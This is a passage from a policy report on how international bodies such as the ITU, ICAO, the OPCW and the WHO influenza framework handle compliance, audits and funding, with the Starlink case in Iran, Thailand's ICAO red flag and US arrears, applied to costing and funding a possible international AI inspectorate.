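China pays less to the ITU than Germany does, although China's economy is several times larger, and no one can require it to pay more. But the ITU depends less on any one country than the OPCW does. The United States supplies about 10% of members' contributions to the ITU, compared with 22% at the OPCW.

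Letting members choose how much they contribute has not produced growing budgets. The ITU has not changed the contribution unit, which is set in francs, since 2006, so inflation has reduced its value. The ITU's Council has provisionally left it unchanged for 2028 to 2031. Members nevertheless keep giving the organisation more work. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reports that 179 countries meeting in Doha in November agreed to expand the ITU's work on artificial intelligence, resilient networks and space communications.

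### Complaints about interference

The ITU cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter. A government that suffers interference first contacts the government responsible, then asks the Bureau for help, and finally takes the case to the Board. Most governments cooperate because they may need the same favour in return.

Some countries do not follow the rules. Italian radio stations have disturbed broadcasts in neighbouring countries for years. In July 2026 the Board said it was deeply disappointed with Italy's lack of progress and again urged it to act. At the same meeting, Lithuania complained about jamming of satellite navigation near the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports, and the Board could only urge it to stop. Italy's case is more telling because Italy ignores the rules even though it is not at war or in dispute with its neighbours.

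### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has no licence in Iran, but people smuggle its terminals into the country to get around government censorship. Norway filed the main Starlink system with the ITU, so it has to answer for the system at the ITU. The United States has also registered satellites that support the service.

Iran complained to the Board in March 2023, and its legal case was strong. The Radio Regulations and a 2019 resolution allow a ground terminal to transmit only with the permission of the country it is in. The country that filed the satellites must limit their use to authorised terminals "to the extent practicable".

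According to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, a public record of the case, Norway and the United States replied that SpaceX did not sell the service in Iran, that its contracts prohibited use there, and that it had disabled every terminal Iran had identified. They said it was not practical to check the location of every terminal. But users in Iran were seeing a warning in English and Persian, which suggested to the Board that the system could already locate them. SpaceX had also cut off unlicensed users in other countries, and in 2025 it disabled more than 2,500 terminals in one area.

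Norway then relied more on the wording of the rules, and in late 2025 it declined to force SpaceX to act without an explicit requirement. This was a better argument, because the Board itself had called the duty to locate and disable terminals "implied". The United States added that the Board was exceeding its mandate.

The Board's strongest measure was agreeing to Iran's request for a public web page on the case, despite American and Norwegian concerns. In March 2026 it found that Norway had not complied with its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies on that ground. Iran asked for a suspension again in July, and the Board gave the same answer. Neither Norway nor the United States replied to the July complaint.

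The Board could delete China's BLMIT-1 from the register because China had not shown that the network was operating. Iran cannot use the same rule against Starlink, which is clearly operating. Even a suspension would not have disconnected anyone, because it would have affected Starlink's legal protection from interference, not its satellites' ability to transmit.

Few governments outside Iran wanted the Board to succeed. ASL19's *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's letter* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador wrote to the head of the ITU during mass protests in January 2026, citing the Board's decisions and alleging that "terrorist groups" were using Starlink to coordinate sabotage. The government had by then cut off most of the country's internet access. In 2010, the Board had urged Iran itself to stop jamming European satellites that carried Persian-language news. The licensing rule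 applies regardless of why a country refuses a service, so it protects governments that censor as fully as democracies that want to regulate their own networks.

Iran has since turned to ordinary diplomacy. PressTV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026) reports that on 4 October the foreign ministry criticised Norway for failing in its duties as the registering state. The Board will describe the problem to the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027, where member states can change the Radio Regulations. They could give the Board power to suspend a satellite system, but countries that register large constellations would be accepting a penalty that might fall on their own companies.

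## Aviation safety audits and accident reports at ICAO

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), founded in 1944 and based in Montreal, sets common rules for international flying and has 193 member states. Its auditors check whether each government can supervise its own airlines, airports and air traffic controllers, but they do not inspect the airlines themselves. Like the ITU, ICAO cannot fine a government or stop anyone operating. It publishes the audit results, and other governments decide whether to let an audited country's airlines in. Microsoft cites ICAO mainly for its common standards, but some AI researchers are more interested in the audits as a template for certifying countries' AI regulation.

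### Standards that a state may decline

ICAO's standards are set out in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, and cover matters such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. Under Article 38, a state that does not meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. The chairman of an ICAO committee pointed out in 2004 that falling short of a standard is therefore not in itself a breach of the treaty.

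Article 33 gives states a reason to comply anyway. Countries must recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, but only if the issuing country meets the minimum standards. If a country falls below them, others have legal grounds to turn its aircraft away.

Many states do not handle the notifications well. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting differences. About 80% have trouble publishing the significant ones in the official handbook that foreign pilots and airlines rely on.

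National regulators inspect the airlines themselves. The airlines' trade association, IATA, also runs its own audits of airlines based on ICAO's standards.

### What the auditors ask

ICAO divides a government's job of overseeing aviation safety into eight "critical elements". The table gives the average scores of the 159 states that have had at least one audit or other check under the current system.

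| Element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| A regulator with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified and trained inspectors | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing of pilots, airlines and others | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
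| Correction of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Governments find it easier to pass rules than to act on them. In West and Central Africa, the average ICAO audit score is 83% for aviation law but only 36% for correcting safety problems. Money is part of the reason. About 45% of states worldwide cannot reliably recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines pay better.

The auditors work from a standard list of "protocol questions", 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. One group of questions concerns whether the regulator has a working programme for inspecting its airlines. An audit then runs as follows:

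1. The state supplies its laws, procedures and other evidence through ICAO's online system.
2. Auditors visit the regulator and look for proof that it follows its own procedures.
3. If the evidence for a question is insufficient, they mark it "not satisfactory" and issue a finding.
4. The state corrects the problem and submits new evidence. ICAO can check a new regulation from Montreal, but it sends a team to confirm changes in day-to-day practice.

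The score, called "effective implementation", is a simple percentage:

*Score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100*

For a hypothetical country that builds no aircraft, 40 of the 790 audit questions might not apply. If auditors marked 525 of the other 750 satisfactory, the country would score 70%. Correcting 30 findings would then raise its score to 74%.

All questions have equal weight, so those 30 corrections count the same whether they are new regulations or properly trained inspectors, although the inspectors would probably do more for safety. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that most affect flight safety.

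The audits have become much rarer. From 2005 to 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 a year and required every member to host at least one. From 2022 to 2024, it completed a total of 36, plus six narrower ones. At that pace, the average state would wait about 16 years for a full audit. ICAO tries to compensate by choosing states according to risk and by checking between audits whether states have corrected the problems found. But ten states postponed planned visits in those three years, and six, including Somalia and Yemen, have never had an audit. ICAO depends on experts whom governments nominate as auditors, and only two of the 114 on its list at the end of 2024 were under 40.

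Repeat audits show some progress. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO also compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number expected at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. The actual number is far lower, but ICAO acknowledges that aircraft and navigation equipment also improved greatly over that time. The comparison therefore cannot show how many accidents the audits prevented.

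### Why the audits became compulsory and public

In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether the regulators of countries whose airlines flew to the United States met ICAO's standards, FlightGlobal reported. ICAO had no such programme until 1995, when some members complained that nobody was making sure governments did their job.

ICAO's first assessment programme was voluntary and funded by donations, and only the assessed state saw the results. By the autumn of 1998, 85 states had asked for an assessment and ICAO had completed 70, according to Warwick. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* reports that these assessments confirmed a worldwide problem. Aviation chiefs meeting in 1997 concluded that every state should face the same audit, funded from the regular budget. Each government had to sign an identical agreement with ICAO, without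 changes.

ICAO's compulsory audits began in 1999. FlightGlobal reported that members made it a condition that the audits be used only for safety, to prevent commercial exploitation. All members could now read a summary of each audit, but the public could not.

By July 2004, ICAO had audited 181 states, and many had still not corrected their faults. Six major fatal accidents occurred in August and September 2005. In an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2006), the president of ICAO's Council, its governing body, called the crashes "a dramatic reminder" that the weaknesses ICAO's auditors had been finding since 1999 were still there. He called a conference, at which 153 states agreed to put their audit results on ICAO's public website.

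By mid-2008 every member had consented, but each could choose how much to disclose. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) noted that a state might post its full report or only a one-page chart. Foreign regulators could read the full report either way, so the choice mainly affected passengers and journalists.

A score is also a poor measure of urgent danger. In 2007 ICAO therefore added a separate warning, the "significant safety concern". It applies when a government lets an airline or other licence holder that does not meet minimum standards keep operating, creating an immediate risk. At first ICAO showed unresolved concerns only to other governments. In 2010 members asked for a way to make them public, and ICAO later began marking the affected countries with a red flag on its website.

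### Thailand's red flag, 2015 to 2017

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, when tourism and the number of airlines were growing fast. According to Bangkok Post's *Prayut*, the auditors raised 33 concerns, mostly about how the regulator had certified airlines. Creedy (2017) notes in *Thailand expects aviation boost after removal of safety "red flag"* that the country scored below the world average in all eight areas for which ICAO publishes scores.

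Other governments learned of the problem before the public did. In late March, Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines. Thailand missed its deadline to fix the problem, and the red flag appeared on 18 June. Thai airlines could continue their existing flights but could not add routes, according to The Star's *Aviation red flag removed against Thailand airline shares jump* (2017). In December, the FAA downgraded Thailand to its lower category, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. The European Union reviewed the case the same month and did not ban any Thai airlines.

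Individual governments, not ICAO, imposed these restrictions. Each government read the auditors' findings and decided what to do about its own airports and airspace, so one audit led to different penalties in different places. This makes the system quick, since no international vote is needed. It also makes the 1998 condition on commercial use hard to enforce, because a government that blocks a foreign airline's new routes also protects its own airlines.

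The restrictions gave Thailand strong reasons to act. It disbanded its Department of Civil Aviation and divided the work among three organisations, including a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT). AviationPros' *ICAO Lifts Thailand Significant Safety Concern* (2017) reports that the British regulator's consulting arm began helping to fix the problems in April 2016. CAAT then re-examined each airline. On 1 September 2017 it stopped 12 of them from flying abroad because they had not yet passed.

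An ICAO team visited from 20 to 27 September to check the corrections. A committee in Montreal considered the team's findings and removed the flag on 6 October, according to CAAT's *Thailand red flag lifted*. The flag had lasted almost 28 months, about as long as Monaco spent on the FATF's grey list. Shares in Thai airlines jumped on news of the removal.

The FAA relied on its own assessment and kept Thailand in the lower category until April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO's decision. A country can therefore satisfy the international auditors and still be barred from new business in a large market.

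### Accident investigation without blame

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, and the country where its operator is based, may send representatives. The investigators should publish a final report within 12 months, or a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident until they finish.

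The only purpose of the investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or legal liability. Police and courts can still pursue the people responsible, but they should do so separately. Otherwise, pilots and controllers would have good reason to withhold information that might help prevent another accident.

For the same reason, Annex 13 protects cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and similar evidence. A state may release them for purposes other than accident investigation only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation and future ones. A court can therefore sometimes obtain a recording, but prosecutors have no automatic right to one.

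Letting several countries take part in an accident investigation provides a check on the country leading it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident mainly to the aircraft's flight-control software. American investigators agreed about the software but argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, and they published their objections. Both countries had an interest in the outcome, since the airline was Ethiopian and the manufacturer American, but outsiders could at least compare the two accounts.

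This system is much weaker in practice than on paper. Accident investigation has the lowest average score of the eight subject areas that ICAO audits, at 56%. The audit results for 2022 to 2024 show where it breaks down:

| What a state should have | Share of states that have it |
|---|---|
| An independent investigation authority | 44% |
| Measures to keep safety and judicial investigations apart | 41% |
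| A process for investigating serious incidents that were not accidents | 38% |
| Procedures for sending accident data to ICAO in the standard format | 28% |

More than half of states also lack legal provisions to protect voice recordings, so a pilot who speaks frankly to investigators there depends on prosecutors choosing not to use those statements.

The standard-format data goes into ADREP, ICAO's shared accident and incident database. Each entry uses common codes for the type of aircraft, the phase of flight and what went wrong, so analysts can look for the same fault in different countries. Because so few states have procedures for sending the data, the database cannot give a reliable count, particularly of near misses. Researchers can find most fatal airline crashes in news reports, but near misses don't make headlines, so other countries usually don't learn about those that nobody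 reports.

Some governments also withhold finished reports or publish very little. Three years after a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, China had not published a final report.

### What the audits cost

ICAO's *Budget of the Organization* (2025) provides 376.6 million Canadian dollars for 2026 to 2028. Assessed contributions supply 89% of this. Most of the rest comes from a fund financed by sales of publications, training and other services.

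The safety audit programme gets CAD 22.9 million over the three years, or 6% of the total. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits, follow-up checks and workshops from 2022 to 2024. If it carries out about as many this time, each will cost roughly CAD 230,000. The true cost is higher because governments such as Canada, China, France and the United States lend experts. When continuous monitoring replaced compulsory audits, ICAO also planned to offer extra audits to states that requested and paid for them.

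Members have long kept their contributions flat in cash terms, which ICAO blames for the loss of essential expertise. For 2026 to 2028, members added a one-time CAD 18.9 million, which will not count towards the next budget. ICAO estimated that its full plan would cost CAD 703.5 million, nearly twice its regular budget.

ICAO considers a country's importance in aviation as well as its income when setting its contribution. In 2025 Qatar, home to a large international airline, owed 1.59% of the total, while India owed 0.99%. The minimum is 0.06%, or about CAD 76,000 a year. Tuvalu owes this amount, although ICAO has never audited the country.

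The United States owes the largest share of members' contributions, 21.7%. ICAO's *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026) record that it had paid only half of its CAD 27.4 million for 2025 by the end of the year. The unpaid half made up 81% of what members still owed for 2025. In autumn 2025, US transport secretary Sean Duffy warned at the Assembly, the meeting of all members, that future American support would depend on ICAO's progress with reform, as AVweb's *U.S. Questions ICAO Safety Priorities* reports.

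### When a government itself endangers a flight

The audits are based on the assumption that a government wants safe aviation but may lack the means to achieve it. Belarus challenged that assumption on 23 May 2021, when its air traffic controllers falsely told a Ryanair crew flying from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board. The plane diverted to Minsk with a fighter jet nearby, and police arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist, and his companion.

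Britain and the European Union closed their airspace to Belarusian airlines within two weeks, and ICAO's Council ordered a fact-finding investigation. In January 2022 the investigators concluded that the threat was deliberately false, but they could not establish who was behind it. Belarus had not made the controller who handled the flight available to them. He had left the country and later gave the investigators his account and recordings. In July 2022 the Council found that senior Belarusian officials had ordered the false warning, and it condemned the government for unlawful interference with a flight.

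The investigators thus needed an insider, as inspectors did with Iran's enrichment site at Natanz. The condemnation had some value because it replaced competing accusations with an official finding, but it came more than a year after the airspace bans and added no further penalty.

Russia presented a different problem in 2022, when Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine required leasing companies to take back their aircraft. Russia kept more than 400 of them, worth around $10 billion, and let its airlines register them in Russia even though many were still registered in Bermuda or Ireland. The Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once, because each might assume the other is checking it. Bermuda had already suspended its airworthiness certificates for the planes because its inspectors could no longer confirm they were safe.

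ICAO put a red flag on Russia in mid-2022. Europe and North America had closed their airspace to Russian airlines months earlier, so the flag had little further effect there. It mattered more to countries that had not imposed sanctions. China, for example, reportedly refused entry to Russian airlines' foreign-owned aircraft unless the airlines could show that the planes were no longer registered abroad. The aircraft continued to fly inside Russia, where no foreign government could stop them.

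ICAO's members then used the one penalty they control directly. They voted Russia off the Council in 2022, and in 2025 Russia received 87 of the 93 votes it needed to return, according to AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*. Russia remains a member of ICAO and paid 95% of its 2025 contribution.

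## Who pays, and what happens when they stop

Governments supply most of the money for the eight arrangements, and the United States pays the most in at least five. The budgets below are for 2024 to 2026, except the biosafety protocol's, which dates from 2019.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Main source | Largest payer | Penalty for not paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €439.0 million | About 2,500 | Assessed | US, about 25% | Vote lost at two years' arrears |
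| OPCW | €82.9 million | About 500 | Assessed | US, 22% | Vote lost at two years' arrears |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | 325 | Assessed | US, about 22% | Vote lost after about a year |
| FATF | €14.3 million | 68 | Members' fees; 34% voluntary | Larger economies pay more | No vote to lose, since members decide by consensus |
| Global Forum (tax) | A fee-funded unit in the OECD | OECD staff | Members' fees | Larger economies pay more | No vote to lose, since members decide by consensus |
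| Biosafety protocol | $2.7 million | Shared with parent convention | Assessed | China (the US is not a party) | No loss of vote |
| ITU | CHF 160.1 million | Several hundred | Contributions that members choose | US, about 10% | Vote lost at two years' arrears; unpaid satellite filings cancelled after six months |
| ICAO | About CAD 126 million | Several hundred | Assessed | US, 21.7% | Vote suspended at three years' arrears |

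### How each source affects independence

An assessed contribution is a legal debt, so a member has no right to attach conditions to it. The weakness of this system is that it relies heavily on a few members. Under the UN scale for 2026, the United States owes 22% and China 20%, followed by Japan with 6.9% and Germany with 5.7%. An agency that uses this scale can survive a default by almost any member except the United States or China.

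Voluntary contributions give donors much more control than mandatory ones. They supply 95% of the budget of the International Organization for Migration and over 75% of the World Health Organization's (WHO), according to Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024). Curl cites observers who believed the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese donations. That explanation is doubtful, because China gives little voluntary money. In 2024 it gave the whole UN system $265 million, compared with $11 billion from the United States. If the WHO did defer to China, it probably did so more for access to Chinese data than for money.

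Revenue from user fees, such as the ITU's charges for satellite filings, depends on how much the service is used. The OPCW also charges for a service, since countries destroying chemical weapons reimburse it for verifying the destruction. In its 2026 budget, it expects only €247,835 from these reimbursements (OPCW, 2025).

An industry levy is a charge on companies that benefit from a shared system, whether or not they order a particular service. None of the eight arrangements relies on such a levy, but the WHO's influenza network does.

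### Unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, according to *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo, President of the Better World Campaign* (Yeo, 2026). The campaign lobbies for American support of the UN. *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (United Nations, 2026) reports that members ended that year owing a record $1.57 billion. By 30 April 2026 the United States owed $2.04 billion, about $1.3 billion of it from earlier years. China owed $429 million, less than its 2026 bill, and Japan owed $152 million.

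The United States also held back money from specialised agencies. In October, ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a Washington Post report, said that the United States had paid about 20% of its OPCW dues for the year. The unpaid part would be about €14 million, or two-thirds of the OPCW's shortfall. Other members therefore owed the rest, and 32 of them had been in arrears the previous November. The United States was also behind on its payments to ICAO, the CTBTO and the IAEA, and Reuters reported that it owed the World Trade Organization (WTO) 23 million Swiss francs.

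Voluntary funding was no more reliable. The Center for Global Development found that, partway through the 2025 fiscal year, the US government had committed none of a $437 million fund for voluntary contributions to international organisations.

The UN's own rules made the shortage worse. The secretariat had to return unspent money to members as credits against future bills, even if the money had never arrived. Suppose members approve a budget of 100 and one of them withholds its 22% share:

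1. The UN collects 78 and spends 78. On paper, 22 is unspent.
2. It credits that 22 to all members, so next year's bills for another budget of 100 total only 78.
3. If the same member withholds again, the UN collects about 61.

UN officials expected to return about $1.3 billion to member states in 2027, even though the UN had never collected that money. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule so that only states with no debts to the UN receive credits for unspent funds, according to The Manila Times' *UN changes budget rule to cope with financial crisis*. The United States, China and Japan account for 49% of assessed contributions, so the UN could keep about half the credits if all three still owed money when it calculated them. Members that had paid in full could still claim their share. Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) describes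 the relief as temporary.

The OPCW has a milder version of this problem. Payments that arrive too late to spend become a "cash surplus", which was €3.4 million for 2023. Its members made an exception and agreed to spend much of it on cybersecurity, building security and work in Syria.

### Washington's reasons and the critics' reply

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all US membership in international organisations. In January 2026 he announced withdrawal from 66 of them, including the IPCC, one of the models Guterres had suggested for AI. The White House argued that Americans had "spent billions on these organizations with little return", according to Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations*.

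The United States withholds money from organisations it has not left for a different reason, which is to press them to change. GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* reports that in April Washington refused to release what it owed unless the UN cut costs and countered Chinese influence. One demand concerned a discretionary fund that China finances in the Secretary-General's office. A UN spokesman replied that assessed contributions were "a treaty obligation", according to *US Won't Pay UN Dues Unless China Cuts Contributions*.

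The best argument for financial pressure is that it has worked. In *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, Schaefer (2026), a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, testifies that it has historically been the most effective way to reform the UN. In the late 1990s Congress agreed to pay old debts to the UN in return for changes that included a lower American share of its costs. In December 2025 members cut the UN's budget by $270 million, or about 7%, and abolished 2,900 posts. Washington later paid $160 million of its arrears to the regular budget and $684 million for peacekeeping, which Schaefer considers a necessary reward.

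Yeo describes the same budget cuts as a success but argues that the United States achieves more when it pays. The cost per peacekeeper fell by 18% between 2010 and 2015, when the United States was mostly up to date with its peacekeeping dues. The recent shortage forced the UN to withdraw a quarter of its peacekeepers. Its force in the Democratic Republic of the Congo fell from nearly 10,500 soldiers to about 8,100, although that force was supposed to monitor a ceasefire Washington wanted. Yeo also warns that rivals take the United States' place when it stops paying. China became the largest contributor to UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after the United States stopped funding it.

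Both witnesses are advocates, but the evidence supports part of each case. Withholding contributions clearly helps cut budgets. It is harder to show that withholding improves an agency's work. In January 2026, the State Department's inspector general found that the responsible bureau had struggled to measure the results of UN management reform.

The argument that withholding money gives the United States leverage is weakest for technical agencies. The administration requested money for the IAEA, ICAO, the ITU and the OPCW in its 2026 budget, and *The US's tougher stance on multilateral formats*, from the Polish research institute PISM, finds that it has consistently viewed such bodies favourably. Stricker notes that the State Department itself says the two non-proliferation agencies short of US money advance American security. Schaefer blames the shortfall on a review that should have taken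 180 days. He also complains that the government has rarely explained its decisions, and an agency cannot meet conditions it has not been given.

The United States also paid late before this administration. Since the 1980s it has paid some dues on a deferred schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress has long blocked money for particular purposes. In July 2026 the State Department reportedly told Congress that it planned to pay $725 million of its UN arrears. If the United States pays too little, it could lose its General Assembly vote in 2027, but it would keep its Security Council veto.

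### The influenza levy

The strongest precedent for making companies pay is the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members adopted the framework in May 2011, after four years of talks. Under it, countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network contribute money and promise supplies.

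The framework expects companies to cover half of the network's running costs, a share that came to $28 million a year (Hermann 2012, *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use*). Members left open how to divide the bill, and the drug industry proposed a formula based on each firm's sales of flu vaccine in normal seasons, in the last pandemic and in preparation for the next. Campaign groups asked to see the proposal, but the WHO had not published it when Hermann reported.

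According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, the WHO sends a questionnaire each year to existing contributors, flu researchers and all recorded recipients of virus samples. It then sets each manufacturer's amount according to the nature and capacity of its business. In the first full round, the WHO identified almost 200 companies but asked just under 40 to pay, based on sales. Saez (2013), in *WHO Fine-Tuning Pandemic Flu Preparedness Strategy, Use Of Industry Contributions*, reported that most had accepted their amounts.

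Under the original plan, 70% of the money went to preparation, mainly laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries, and 30% to a reserve for the next pandemic. A small part now pays for running the framework.

The companies have paid most of what the WHO asked. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts total collections at $350 million. The full rate would have produced $392 million over the 14 years from 2012 to 2025, so the companies paid about 89% of that, even though the formula was not ready at the start. The trade association IFPMA (2013) described its members' first payments, made without the formula, as "proactive".

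Companies that receive the viruses also sign binding supply contracts. The WHO has more than 100 such contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral medicine and 250,000 test kits. These promises may be worth far more than the cash, but no flu pandemic has tested them.

The levy was easy for the firms to accept because they needed the viruses, the total was fixed, and their own association had designed the formula. The tradeoff was a small levy that has not grown. It was still $28 million in late 2024, and inflation has reduced its value by roughly 30% since 2012.

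Industry has been much less willing to extend the arrangement. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement covering other dangerous pathogens, but left the terms for sharing samples and benefits to an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt that annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026. In the negotiations, IFPMA's *Statement 1 December 2025* (2025) acknowledged a target of setting aside 20% of production in a pandemic, but warned that mandatory payments could drive companies away. Flu vaccine makers know they will need new virus samples every few years, but a firm considering a vaccine for a rare pathogen may never sell one, so it has less reason to pay in advance.

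### What an AI body might cost

Curl, then a law student at Harvard, used the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate the yearly cost of an AI body for each of six functions. He also argued that money would often not be the main obstacle.

| Function | Yearly cost | Obstacle that money would not remove |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Forecasts about AI are subjective |
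| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million | States do not want to give up decisions |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The leading states can act with a few allies instead |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Different sectors need different responses |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies compete for the same chips and staff |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Companies guard their models |

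Each range spans a factor of ten, so the estimates can rule out wrong orders of magnitude but are too broad for setting a budget. The OPCW's budget is near the bottom of the range for enforcing standards, and the IAEA's is near the top. The FATF costs far less than the minimum because governments and banks do most of the work. An AI inspectorate might cost more than the OPCW, since it would need expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Curl puts the budget of Britain's AI safety institute alone at £100 million, more than the OPCW's.

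Curl also proposes five principles for funding an AI body. The eight cases support some of them better than others.

1. **Members that benefit more should pay more.** The WTO bases dues on trade, and ICAO gives weight to aviation. This makes a bill easier to defend, but the United States fell behind at both.
2. **Members in difficulty need flexibility, and other defaulters need penalties.** The physics laboratory CERN suspended Greece's fees during its debt crisis. The WTO penalises members after one year, at first by barring them from chairing meetings and withholding some documents. The United States paid enough to leave the WTO's list of defaulters by the end of 2025, but was back on it in 2026. An AI inspectorate could not safely suspend its main service, because a defaulter might be pleased to lose its inspections.
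3. **Core work should survive the loss of all voluntary money.** This is sensible but insufficient, since the worst shortages of 2025 and 2026 were in assessed contributions.
4. **Formal rules should govern earmarked gifts.** Curl endorses requiring several donors for each project and limiting any one donor's share. The OPCW's work in Syria illustrates the need, because members decided to fund it mainly from donations and Koblentz reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.
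5. **The body should earn some of its own income.** Curl points out that the ITU recovered 20.9% of its 2024 budget from fees and sales. But satellite filing fees, the part most like a regulator's charge, do not cover the cost of the work.

### An €83 million budget with its largest payer missing

For the fifth principle, Curl suggests that member states could require about 45 leading AI companies to pay roughly $200,000 each for a yearly audit. The fees would total about $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million. The example below applies them to a hypothetical AI inspectorate with a budget of €83 million, about the size of the OPCW's, when a member withholds its 22% share. It uses an exchange rate of about $1.10 to the euro.

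| | If audits cost the body nothing | If each audit costs it $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution withheld | €18.3 million | €18.3 million |
| Fees left after the cost of audits | €8.2 million | €2.1 million |
| **Gap remaining** | **€10.1 million** | **€16.2 million** |
| Share of gap filled | 45% | 11% |

The first column is unrealistic, because the body has to pay its auditors. A fee that only covers the cost of the audit fills none of the gap. A reserve the size of the OPCW's target of €8–9 million would cover about half the gap, but only once.

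If each audit cost $150,000, a fee of about $595,000 per company would close the gap completely. Large AI companies could afford that. Curl notes that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with a US law on financial reporting. But anything above the cost of the audit is in effect a tax, which national legislatures would have to impose. Many of the companies are American, so if the US government withheld its own contribution, it could also refuse to make them pay.

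### National income, computing power or company revenue

Dues based on national income are the easiest to calculate, since the UN already has a scale that governments accept. But that scale is a poor guide to which countries develop AI. GZERO Media notes that it also reduced China's dues in the past because income per head there was low.

Dues based on computing power would follow AI development more closely. But if one country had 70% of the world's AI computing power, it would owe €58 million of an €83 million budget, and the body could not survive if that country stopped paying. Capping each country's share at 22% would limit that danger but shift most of the bill back to countries with less AI.

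Charging for computing power would also give governments and companies a reason to hide it, which would damage any system that relied on them to declare it. The International Maritime Organization bases dues on the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet. Owners register ships wherever it suits them, so Panama and Liberia are among its largest payers. Members of an AI body would face a similar problem when deciding whether a data centre in the Gulf that an American company rents counts as American.

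Company revenue is easier to audit, and the influenza levy shows that a sales formula can work. A levy on AI revenue would miss military laboratories and developers that give their models away. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or online shopping could also argue for years about how much of it comes from AI. In 2012 James Love, a campaigner on drug patents, suggested that each flu company state what its patents were worth and pay on that basis. The WHO could buy a licence at the stated price, which would discourage low estimates. A similar rule for AI models would raise serious security problems, since the governance body might hold the technology it was meant to control.

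Charging companies also creates the greatest risk of capture, meaning that a regulator starts to serve the firms it supervises. A handful of companies would probably pay most of a levy on revenue, and any of them could threaten to move or to challenge the charge in court. The influenza levy largely avoids this problem because it pays mainly for laboratories and disease surveillance, and the WHO does not license the companies' vaccines. An AI body funded by audit fees would be more like the credit rating agencies, which earned fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they overrated before the 2008 financial crisis.

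Governments could reduce the risk by collecting the levy themselves, fixing the rate for several years and preventing companies from choosing their auditors. They could also pay the inspectors from assessed contributions and spend company money on shared testing tools or help for poorer countries. If a company then stopped paying, those services would lose funding, but its inspectors would still be paid.

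## What makes states report truthfully and obey

A well-funded secretariat can still receive false declarations, and a state can report accurately while continuing to break the rules. The eight arrangements handle these problems very differently, including in who gathers the evidence. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that treaties organise this work in many ways; under the NPT, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's own staff carry out routine and special inspections.

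| Arrangement | Who files | Who can read it | Independent check | Who imposes the penalty | Has it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Governments | Agency staff; the board in disputed cases | Inspections, seals, cameras, samples | Security Council; individual governments | Confirmed Iran's breach; missed Iraq's secret programme |
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Governments, using company data | Staff; other members see part of it | Inspections and laboratory tests | Member states; Security Council | Verified destruction of declared stocks; could not make Assad's Syria declare the rest |
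| Nuclear tests (CTBTO) | Monitoring stations in host countries | All member states | The data are physical evidence | Nobody under the treaty until it is in force | Recorded all six North Korean tests; could not stop them |
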